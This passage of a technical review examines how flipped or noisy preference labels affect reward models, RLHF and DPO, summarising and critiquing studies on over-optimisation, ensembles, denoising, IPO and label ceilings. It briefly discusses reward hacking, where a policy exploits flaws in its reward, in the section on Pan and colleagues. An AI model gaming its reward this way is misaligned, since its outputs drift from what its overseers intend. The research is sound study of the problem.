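| Base model | Training pairs | No added noise | 25% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | 68.8% | 66.0% |
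| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | 72.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40,000 | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 400,000 | 76.6% | 74.5% |

In theory, a flip rate of 25% quadruples the number of labels needed, so 400,000 noisy pairs should be about as useful as 100,000 clean ones. The first model's 69.5% fits this well, since it lies between the two clean results. The second model did slightly worse than predicted, matching its result with 40,000 clean pairs.

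Noise reduced accuracy on unfamiliar data more when the training set was small. With 40,000 pairs, the second model's RewardBench average fell from 75.7% to 67.5%. Two thirds of that drop came from reasoning questions, where accuracy fell from 75% to 53%. With 400,000 pairs, the average fell by about one point.

### How optimisation magnifies errors

Suppose the reference policy invents a convincing citation once in 10,000 responses, and the reward model mistakenly scores those responses 1 point above all the others. With beta at 0.1, the best policy under that reward multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and invents a citation 69% of the time. With beta at 0.2, it invents one 1.5% of the time. Responses this rare would hardly ever appear among the labelled pairs, so the mistake would barely affect measured accuracy, and annotators would have had little chance to correct it.

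Random errors in the reward model also reduce how much optimisation improves responses. Best-of-N sampling, a simple way to optimise against a reward model, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 across responses, and the reward model adds independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 above average, but only half of that will be real quality, a gain of about 1.8. With a perfect reward model, the gain would be 2.5. If flipped labels halve the quality differences in the scores but leave the errors as large as before, the gain falls to 1.1. Restoring it to 1.8 requires halving the errors, which takes roughly four times as many labels.

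In that example, a larger N always improves true quality, but by less than the increase in scores. Quality falls, as it does in over-optimisation, only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring responses. That can happen when a few responses are greatly overrated, as with the invented citations, or when the policy shifts towards kinds of response that the reward model wasn't trained to score.

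Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of gold reward in 2022, with learned reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and found that these formulas fitted the change in gold reward well:

$$\text{best-of-}N:\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning}:\; d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-N, gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. Larger reward models generally reached higher peaks. The labels in these experiments always favoured the response with the higher gold reward, so over-optimisation happens even without label noise.

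Label noise may still make overoptimisation worse. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) used language models in place of annotators to simulate preference training. Policies trained on human preferences improved and then got worse. The researchers reproduced this pattern with simulated annotators that used several models and prompts and had 25% of their labels flipped, but not with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt. Because the two setups also differed in their models and prompts, this comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of the flips.

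### Reward-model ensembles

Reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points tend to agree on familiar responses and disagree on strange ones. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) treats that disagreement as a sign that the reward may be unreliable. The researchers repeated the Gao, Schulman and Hilton set-up with and without 25% label noise, and scored each response by either the lowest score in the ensemble or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With and without the noise, this scoring almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling and improved the final gold reward by up to 70%. With PPO, it reduced over-optimisation, and combining the ensemble with a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation.

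An accuracy test would show very little of this benefit. When Duan and colleagues averaged three reward models trained on 40,000 pairs without added noise, accuracy on held-out labels rose by only 1.1 points for one base model and 0.6 for the other. An ensemble helps mainly with responses that one model overrates by chance. It can't detect a bias in the labels, because every member learns the same bias and so their scores agree.

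Ensembles can also pick out suspicious labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and averaged their score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses in each pair. In about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response scored higher on average, although all ten models had trained on the human label. On a validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the chosen response led by the most, and for 16.4% of the 500 where it trailed by the most. Near a gap of zero, agreement was 54.4%. As with Cleanlab's flags, some of the labels that conflict with the ensemble's scores may reflect real minority preferences rather than mistakes.

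### Policies trained on noisy and denoised rewards

Wang and colleagues then trained policies with PPO, using reward models trained on data in which they had flipped or softened the suspicious labels. They removed the KL penalty to make any instability easier to see. With the ordinary reward model, the policy's KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, whereas with the denoised reward models it grew steadily. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the denoised models clearly better on harmful prompts, but the improvement was smaller on ordinary requests for help.

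The ordinary reward model predicted the original human labels in the validation set better than the denoised models did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, because the denoised models performed more steadily on labels from GPT-4. If they are right, selecting a reward model by its accuracy on noisy human labels would have meant choosing the one that was worse for training the policy. But GPT-4 both supplied the alternative labels and judged the policies, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4's preferences.

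Pan and colleagues flipped labels in a safety dataset and compared an ordinary reward model with one trained without labels that conflicted with those of similar responses. They then trained policies with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, and had another language model judge their safety on three benchmarks.

| Policy | Reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
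|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.727 | 0.217 | 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Denoised | 0.745 | 0.268 | 0.684 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Ordinary | 0.953 | 0.784 | 0.782 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Denoised | 0.965 | 0.820 | 0.795 |

The policies improved by a modest 1 to 5 points, although denoising had cut the reward model's squared error by 36% in the main test on the same safety dataset. Pan and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward. The scores alone can't establish that, since a less informative reward model would also produce a less safe policy. The comparison also has no policy trained on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much the noise lowered the scores or how much of that loss denoising recovered.

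Duan and colleagues redesigned the reward model to stop it from relying on incidental properties such as length. Their model represents each response as a set of non-negative features and computes the reward as a weighted sum. It learns a probability distribution for each feature and weight, starting from the assumption that most are close to zero. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse response is often longer, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

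The Bayesian model predicted labels better than the ordinary one at every noise level tested, which the paper presents as resilience to noise. However, flipping 25% of the labels hurt both models by similar amounts. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, the ordinary model lost 2.8 points on held-out labels and the Bayesian one lost 2.4. With 400,000 pairs, both lost 2.6. Most of the Bayesian model's lead was already there before the labels were flipped. It also trained with a learning rate five times as high, which may account for some of that lead.

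Duan and colleagues tested for over-optimisation by using a larger reward model as the gold reward and sampling up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary reward model gave its chosen responses the highest scores, but those responses had the lowest gold reward. Responses chosen by the Bayesian model continued to score well on the gold reward. They don't report adding noise for this test, so it supports their design as a defence against over-optimisation in general.

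The paper's PPO results are weaker than its reported averages suggest. It reports that training with the Bayesian reward raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks by 12.2 points for one policy and 6.6 for another, but the printed averages for the untrained policies don't match the individual scores. Recalculating from those scores gives gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the first gain comes from a trivia benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. For the second policy, four of the five alternative reward methods in the same table did better than the Bayesian reward. GPT-4.1 preferred the first policy to its untrained version in 50% of comparisons and the untrained version in 22%, with the rest ties, but this doesn't show that an ordinary reward model would have done worse.

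### Why a more accurate reward model can be a worse teacher

Razin and colleagues attribute part of the weak link between reward model accuracy and policy quality to reward variance, which measures how much scores differ among the responses a policy is likely to give. When this variance is low, training is slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

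They tested the idea with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used an existing reward model as the gold reward. They trained five reward models on different proportions of the policy's own responses and data from the public dataset UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked every response perfectly but gave compressed scores. They put all rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
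|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised gold reward more than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch on UltraFeedback, improvement in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy. The negative correlation is partly due to including a perfectly accurate model with deliberately compressed scores among so few models. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation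 with improvement, at 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. Gold reward levelled off sooner with the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Training with the more accurate ones generally reached a given gold reward with less movement away from the reference policy. In a second experiment with public reward models, the highest-variance model produced the biggest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate and gold reward did not rise to match.

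Flipped preference labels also compress the reward model's scores. Rescaling the scores enlarges the model's errors along with the real differences. A noisy reward model can then have high reward variance, much of it from error, so variance alone isn't enough to separate errors from real differences.

The table also shows why benchmark accuracy can mislead. The model trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate of the learned models on that dataset and the least accurate on the policy's own responses, which are the ones it has to score during training. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a similar problem with PPO. Low scores on its benchmark roughly predicted which reward models would train weak policies, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the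 policy or was trained on a different set of prompts. The difference in base model had the stronger effect, and even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve a policy built on a different base model.

### How far a label ceiling limits the policy

A low label ceiling doesn't necessarily mean a low limit on the policy. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) finds that preference training improves a policy if the learned reward ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(learned reward/beta), so when the order is right, better responses always gain probability relative to worse ones, and average true reward can't fall. The gaps between learned rewards affect only how much the policy improves at a given beta.

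Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards, so the sizes of the gaps between them don't matter. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. Suppose every pair in a dataset splits 60/40 and noise then flips 20% of the labels. No model could predict more than 56% of the recorded labels, but a model that had learned the right order would choose the same responses as one trained on perfect labels.

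A bias that annotators share makes their labels easier to predict, which raises the ceiling on the reward model's accuracy. A reward model at that ceiling may therefore train an excellent policy or a bad one, depending on why annotators gave the labels they did.

Random noise limits policies in practice because datasets are finite. It makes the reward model's errors larger relative to the real differences in quality between responses, so developers have to stop training earlier or keep the policy closer to the reference policy. More labels let developers optimise the policy further, but only if the labels cover the kinds of response it moves towards during training.

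It is still unclear how much this reduces quality. Coste and colleagues come closest to measuring it, but they used small models and uniform random flips, which are easier to average out than mistakes concentrated on difficult pairs. A more informative experiment would train separate reward models on the same pairs with clean labels, randomly flipped labels and realistic human errors, then compare the highest gold reward that policies reach with each. Repeating it with more data would show which of those differences shrink.

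## What noise does to DPO

DPO trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, so each label, right or wrong, directly changes how likely the policy is to produce the two responses in its pair. In experiments with random errors, DPO has still improved models when almost half the labels were wrong. Errors that follow a pattern have done far more damage at much lower rates.

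### How a wrong label pulls on the policy

The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each training step. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward, beta times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. Following this gradient downhill raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The σ term is a weight on the pair. It equals the probability that the implicit rewards give to the opposite label, so a pair counts for more when the policy ranks it against its label.

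Every pair's weight starts at 0.5, because the policy and the reference policy are identical and all implicit rewards are zero. Correct and incorrect labels therefore affect the gradient equally at first, and the policy moves towards the majority preference. As it learns from similar pairs, the weights diverge. Once the better response's implicit reward is 3 higher than the other's, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.05 and a mislabelled one has a weight of 0.95, about 20 times as much. If 5% of similar pairs are mislabelled, their combined gradient then roughly cancels that of the other 95%, and the gap stops growing. After that, the network can lower the training loss only by memorising individual pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

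Removing the weight isn't a solution, because the language model degenerated when Rafailov and colleagues tried it. The weight also can't exceed 1, so a wrong label's weight can at most double from its starting value of 0.5.

The reward-model loss in RLHF has the same weighting, so RLHF shares this sensitivity to wrong labels. But a wrong label in DPO directly makes the policy more likely to write the bad response word for word, whereas in RLHF it raises the response's score, which matters only if the policy later produces something similar.

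### One label per pair and the pull of the reference policy

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem that arises even when annotators make no mistakes. If 80% of people prefer one response but the dataset has only one label for the pair, the observed split is 100/0. Three labels would still be unanimous 52% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 100/0 split implies an infinite reward gap, so the best policy for these data never produces the losing response, whatever the value of beta.

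When a pair has only one label, widening the gap between its two implicit rewards always lowers the loss, and DPO has no separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Beta only sets how far the policy's probabilities must move to produce a given gap. If the gap can grow without limit, a large beta delays that movement but doesn't stop it.

Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses and three labels, in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. At every beta they tried, the trained DPO policy always produced the first response. In another test, one response never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero. Such responses are common in real data. If each response appears in only one pair, half of them never win.

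RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty in the second stage can then keep the policy close to the reference model. They did not test this explanation on language models.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the gap a finite target. For each labelled pair, it minimises

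$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

A single label multiplies the odds of the chosen response by at most 1.6 when beta is 1, and by at most 148 when beta is 0.1. The loss rises if the odds increase by more than this, so beta controls the final policy even when every pair has only one label.

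Random flips also have a simpler effect on IPO than on DPO. If a share p of labels favours the first response of an isolated pair, IPO's squared loss is smallest when the gap is (2p − 1)/(2β). A flip rate of e multiplies 2p − 1 by 1 − 2e, so it shrinks every gap by the same factor. With unlimited labels, a flip rate of 20% has the same effect as raising β by two thirds, and lowering β would undo it for all pairs. No single β can do that for DPO, because flips shrink its large gaps proportionally more than its small ones.

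For the necklace pair, with its 60/40 split, IPO with beta at 0.1 would give the long answer 73% of the time, compared with 98% for DPO. But beta has a different meaning in each loss, so this doesn't show that IPO generally gives less extreme results.

### How far DPO gets in fitting its labels

In practice, training usually stops long before a policy reaches the extremes that Azar and colleagues describe. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Implicit reward accuracy instead measures how often the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one relative to the reference policy.

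Most of the preference-trained models tested had a ranking accuracy below 60%. The table shows results for four of them on AlpacaFarm validation data. The ideal figures are the median accuracies, over a range of betas, that perfect training would achieve given the annotators' vote shares.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ideal | Adjusted for length | Ideal, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
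| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

Gemma and Llama 2 Chat, which their developers trained with RLHF, did no better than the two DPO models. The unadjusted scores fall below 50% because annotators often choose the longer response, which tends to have a lower probability. This is because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words. The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, although a handful of votes can be unanimous by chance.

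Chen and colleagues also trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF and tracked how they ranked the training pairs. In the Pythia 2.8B run they describe in most detail, the loss fell steadily, but when the validation loss was at its lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the gaps on pairs it already ranked correctly.

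They prove that DPO corrects the ranking of a pair exactly when the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected response is than the chosen one under the reference policy. The loss starts at 0.69. With β at 0.1 and c at 10, it must fall to 0.31 to correct the ranking. With c at 50, which is easy to reach when one response is much longer than the other, it must fall below 0.007.

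Noise makes such corrections even harder. If 20% of labels are flipped, the implicit reward gap can't exceed 1.39 unless the network memorises individual pairs. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 1.39 can reverse the reference policy's ranking only when c is below about 14. The same limit applies to the best policy under RLHF, because DPO and RLHF share a formula.

Low ranking accuracy isn't necessarily a failure. A policy that ranked every training pair as labelled would have memorised all the labelling errors. Chen and colleagues don't recommend the measure as a test of quality. When they tracked it alongside win rate during DPO training, both rose at first. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving.

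### How much win rate falls as noise rises

Gao, Alon and Metzler made the most direct measurements by training small policies, T5 models with 770 million parameters, on labels with known amounts of noise. For each of two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue, they trained an 11-billion-parameter gold reward model on human preferences. They had the policy write eight responses to each prompt, paired the responses at random, and used the gold reward to determine the correct label for each pair.

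They then added one of three types of noise:

- Random noise flipped every label with the same probability.
- Stochastic noise drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so most errors fell on close pairs.
- Gaussian noise added a random error to each response's gold reward before comparing the two, to imitate labels from an imperfect reward model.

They adjusted each type to produce noise rates from 5% to 50%, trained with DPO at a beta of 0.5, and repeated each experiment five to ten times. Win rate was the share of test prompts on which the trained policy's response had a higher gold reward than the original policy's.

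Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, adding ten points could lower it by 20 to 30. Policies still beat the original model more than half the time at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels contain no information, they did slightly worse than the original.

Random flips should produce roughly this pattern. Offsetting them takes 2.8 times as many labels at 20% noise, 25 times as many at 40% and 100 times as many at 45%. The size of the dataset was fixed, so performance held up while there were more labels than needed and then fell quickly. At 50% noise the labels carry no signal, so any advantage the policy still has at 40% must disappear by then.

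The abstract of Gao, Alon and Metzler's paper gives only the steepest figure, that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and other researchers have repeated it as though it applied at any noise level. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite it in *When Human Preferences Flip* without mentioning that it comes from the top of the noise range. If it applied throughout, 30% noise would lower the win rate by 90 points, but Gao, Alon and Metzler found a drop of less than 30. They put typical noise rates at 20 to 40%, mostly below the steep part of the curve.

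The three types of noise did similar harm when their rates were equal, so the researchers conclude that the rate matters more than the type. This conclusion is safe only for errors that are independent from pair to pair, as all of theirs were. Even the Gaussian errors were independent, because each response appeared in only one pair. A real reward model would overrate groups of similar responses, and its mistakes would reinforce each other.

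Xu and colleagues flipped labels according to features of each pair, such as the lengths of the responses and how likely the model was to produce them, so the errors were systematic rather than random. They trained Pythia-1B with DPO on two datasets and measured how often its implicit reward matched clean test labels. A language model also compared the trained model's responses with those it gave before preference training.

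| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH Golden accuracy | HH Golden win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

Flipping 10% of labels on HH Golden lowered win rate by 53 points and left the policy worse than it was before training, even though it still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, the same share of flips lowered win rate by 7 points, and win rate was higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 20%. The 0% row for UltraFeedback is not a clean baseline, because that model trained on a larger and less carefully filtered set. The effect of a given amount of noise on win rate therefore varies across datasets, and accuracy on labelled pairs can be a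 very poor guide to the quality of what the policy writes.

Gao, Alon and Metzler tried three ways to limit the damage from noise. Raising beta generally didn't help, and sometimes made results worse on the summarisation task. Raising dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to discourage memorising, clearly reduced win rates.

Filtering worked better. The researchers used the gold reward to estimate how confident a judge should be about each pair, then discarded pairs below a threshold. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, a threshold of 0.8 improved win rates at every noise rate, despite removing more than half the data, but a threshold of 0.99 removed too much. Filtering didn't help with random noise, because it removes close pairs and random flips are just as common among clear ones. Developers don't have the gold reward, and the benefit would probably be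 smaller with an ordinary reward model in its place.

### When accuracy should hold up

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, explain theoretically why accuracy stays high and then drops. They analyse training for a limited number of steps, with the loss still within a constant factor of its initial value. This is closer to how developers fine-tune language models than much of the earlier theory, which describes models trained until the loss is as low as possible. Their results cover DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss falls to zero once the gap between the preferred and rejected responses is large enough.

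The theorem needs a simplified setting. Each prompt has an embedding, the list of d numbers that represents it in the network's last layer. Embeddings lie on a sphere in two clusters, and each response is a single token. One token is the right answer for prompts in the first cluster, and the other is right for prompts in the second. A number γ describes how tightly the clusters are concentrated. With N training examples and clusters far enough apart, the share of new examples that the model ranks wrongly is, with high probability, at most

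$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{provided that}\quad e \;\le\; \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where c is a constant. The flip rate e appears only in the condition. As long as noise stays below the threshold, the guarantee is as good as it would be with clean labels. The threshold approaches one half as the dataset grows, and for loosely concentrated data the number of examples needed rises at least in proportion to 1/γ²(1 − 2e)², ignoring logarithms. That contains the same multiplier for flipped labels as the calculation for a single pair.

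The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on γ. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ when γ is 1, but 0.47 when γ is 1/8, which is hardly better than guessing even before it is multiplied by c.

Im and Li also prove that the error rate rises in a nearly straight line as the flip rate approaches one half. This follows from symmetry, since flipping 60% of the labels is the same as flipping 40% and then reversing them all. The error curve on one side of 50% therefore mirrors the curve on the other. Any method that treats the two labels alike would behave this way, so finding this pattern in experiments is little evidence for the rest of the theory.

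The more informative tests varied the data. On synthetic clusters, accuracy stayed flat up to higher rates of label flipping when the clusters were tighter or the training set was larger. Im and Li then fine-tuned three Llama models on Anthropic datasets of statements that express a particular attitude, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped. They measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the two kinds of statement.

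| Model | Separation, "desire to remove safety precautions" | Separation, "willingness to make acausal trades" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy stayed high under more noise on the second behaviour, which was better separated. On both behaviours, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to noise and the smallest model was the least robust. DPO, IPO and SLiC showed similar trends.

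These tasks are much easier than judging two long answers. They also measure only whether the model ranks labelled examples correctly, and Xu and colleagues' results show that this measure can be misleading. Im and Li expect the theorem to hold if each example has its own flip probability, with e as the average. That seems doubtful when error rates depend on content. If annotators mostly mislabel one kind of prompt, the errors no longer cancel across the cluster, and most labels for that kind of prompt may be wrong.

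### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its win rate rose and then fell. With small betas, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually performed best after training on a quarter of the data.

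Larger models over-optimised less. IPO over-optimised less than the other two methods, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. Among models of the same size, a policy's win rate was almost unrelated to how accurately its implicit reward ranked the labelled pairs.

The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted to reinforcement learning also described these curves well. The good fit does not show that the cause is the same, because a plain quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted them about equally well, and many humped curves would look similar.

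Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trace the problem to the fact that very different policies can minimise the DPO loss. Suppose one annotator prefers the long necklace answer and another prefers the short one. The loss is lowest whenever the two answers have equal implicit rewards. If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, a policy that gives each answer half the time minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them equally rarely and almost always produces a third response that nobody judged. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy produces, so it penalises a shift to the third response, although the reward model could overrate that response by enough to outweigh the penalty.

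Conflicting labels can create this freedom, but DPO can drift without them. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair and no noise, DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data. IPO's finite target limits the gap between two labelled responses but doesn't stop both from losing probability together.

Some loss of probability for the chosen responses is normal. In the summarisation experiments, win rates first improved as the chosen summaries became less likely, and declined only when their probability fell too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues did not vary the label noise, so their results don't show how much earlier the decline begins when labels are wrong.

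### Systematic errors and the choice of beta

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, varied the reliability of the labels directly. To study what happens when a task is too hard for its human supervisors, they used small language models in the supervisors' place. In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model wrote solutions, many of them wrong, to school mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned from those solutions. A classifier built on the same small model then chose between pairs of the larger model's answers, and the researchers used those choices to train the larger model with DPO. Other experiments covered database queries and instruction-following, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

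DPO added little or nothing to what the larger model had learned from the flawed solutions. On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 35.9% after one round of DPO and fell to 34.1% after four. IPO went from 36.0% to 34.6%, and two losses designed for random flips didn't solve the problem either. These figures come from training on the 15% of choices that the small model was most confident about. Training on all the choices gave a lower accuracy of 32% after one round.

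When the researchers chose the better answer by checking against the known solution, DPO improved the same model, and smaller betas consistently worked better. With the small model's comparisons, small betas made performance worse, and DPO helped only within a narrow range of larger betas.

A large beta limits how much any reward difference can change the policy, which reduces the harm from mistaken labels but also the benefit from correct ones. Suppose the larger model uses a correct method in 10% of its solutions, and the labels give correct methods an implicit reward 1 higher than wrong ones. With beta at 3, the best policy would use a correct method 13% of the time. With beta at 0.1, that would rise to more than 99.9%, but a wrong method that the labels mistakenly favoured by the same amount would gain just as much. Large changes are therefore risky when comparisons are unreliable, even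 though a model that has learned many errors from flawed solutions needs them.

This seems to conflict with Gao, Alon and Metzler, who found that a larger beta didn't help with noisy labels. The difference is probably due to the type of error. Random flips weaken the training signal without biasing it in a consistent direction, so keeping the policy close to the reference model mainly reduces the improvement. The small model's mistakes come from faulty reasoning that recurs across problems, so they consistently push the policy towards certain wrong answers, and a larger beta limits how far it moves towards them.

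Ye and colleagues also ran a test with people, who had one to two minutes to write each response and up to a minute to make each comparison. DPO improved a 70-billion-parameter model in this test. With small betas the model improved quickly and then levelled off, and with large ones it improved slowly. This pattern resembled the results of the simulations with correct comparisons, which suggests that people could compare answers to everyday instructions fairly well in under a minute. The evidence that DPO fails outright therefore comes from the simulated judges. The researchers did not test RLHF with a reward model, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better with the same comparisons.

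## When theory says RLHF and DPO should end at the same place

Shi and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy from the same labels if developers have unlimited labels, training finds the exact optimum at every stage, and the networks can represent both the true reward and the best policy for it. The labels must also follow the Bradley-Terry model, but they can be as random as that model allows, so inconsistent labels on closely matched responses don't by themselves make the two policies differ.

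The labelled pairs come from the reference policy, so unlimited labels cover every response it could produce. The differences between the reward model's scores then match the true reward differences, and reinforcement learning finds π\*, the best policy for that reward. DPO fits its implicit rewards to the same labels, so their differences also match the true ones, and π\* is the only policy for which they do.

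The two methods can also match when the labels are wrong. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove a similar result for any finite dataset. They assume exact optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit rewards. The reward model that best fits the labels is then the DPO policy's implicit reward, and reinforcement learning against it leads back to the DPO policy. (The policy network must also be able to represent that policy.)

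This proof doesn't require accurate labels. Both methods would therefore reach the same policy, good or bad, even if the labels contained random flips, shared biases or mistakes that depend on the pair. The theorem requires a best fit to exist, which isn't guaranteed when each pair has only one label. If there is no best fit, the result depends on when training stops and how it is regularised, which can differ between the two methods.

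### Whether a poor reference policy breaks the match

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two methods match only if RLHF's best policy gives every preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can fail when the reference policy is poor. Suppose the reference policy makes the long necklace answer a thousandth as likely as the short one. With beta at 0.1, a 60/40 preference for the long answer multiplies its odds by 58, so RLHF's best policy still gives the short answer about 17 times as often as the long one.

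Their proof takes this policy and makes the preferred answer slightly more likely. They calculate that the DPO loss falls, and conclude that RLHF's best policy can't also be DPO's. But the calculation counts only labels that favour the long answer, and under the Bradley-Terry model 40% of labels favour the short one. If g is the gap between the two implicit rewards, the expected loss on the pair is

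$$-p\log\sigma(g)\;-\;(1-p)\log\sigma(-g)$$

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − p, which is zero when σ(g) = p. RLHF's best policy has exactly this gap, so it is also DPO's best policy. Widening the gap from 0.41 to 0.61 lowers the loss by 0.08 on each label for the long answer but raises it by 0.12 on each label for the short answer, and the average loss rises from 0.673 to 0.678.

The reference policy has no effect on this result, so the claim fails when labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The disputed step in the proof doesn't rely on the reference policy being poor, so it would also rule out a match with a good reference policy, which contradicts the other half of the theorem.

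The step does work if every label for a pair favours the same response. However, a reward model fitted to those labels would also keep widening the gap between the two responses. In that case the proof compares DPO trained on a few labels with RLHF given the true reward, so the difference comes from the information each method receives rather than from the methods themselves. With a poor reference policy, both methods can still end up favouring the response that most people reject, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge for RLHF.

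### What happens when a model is too limited

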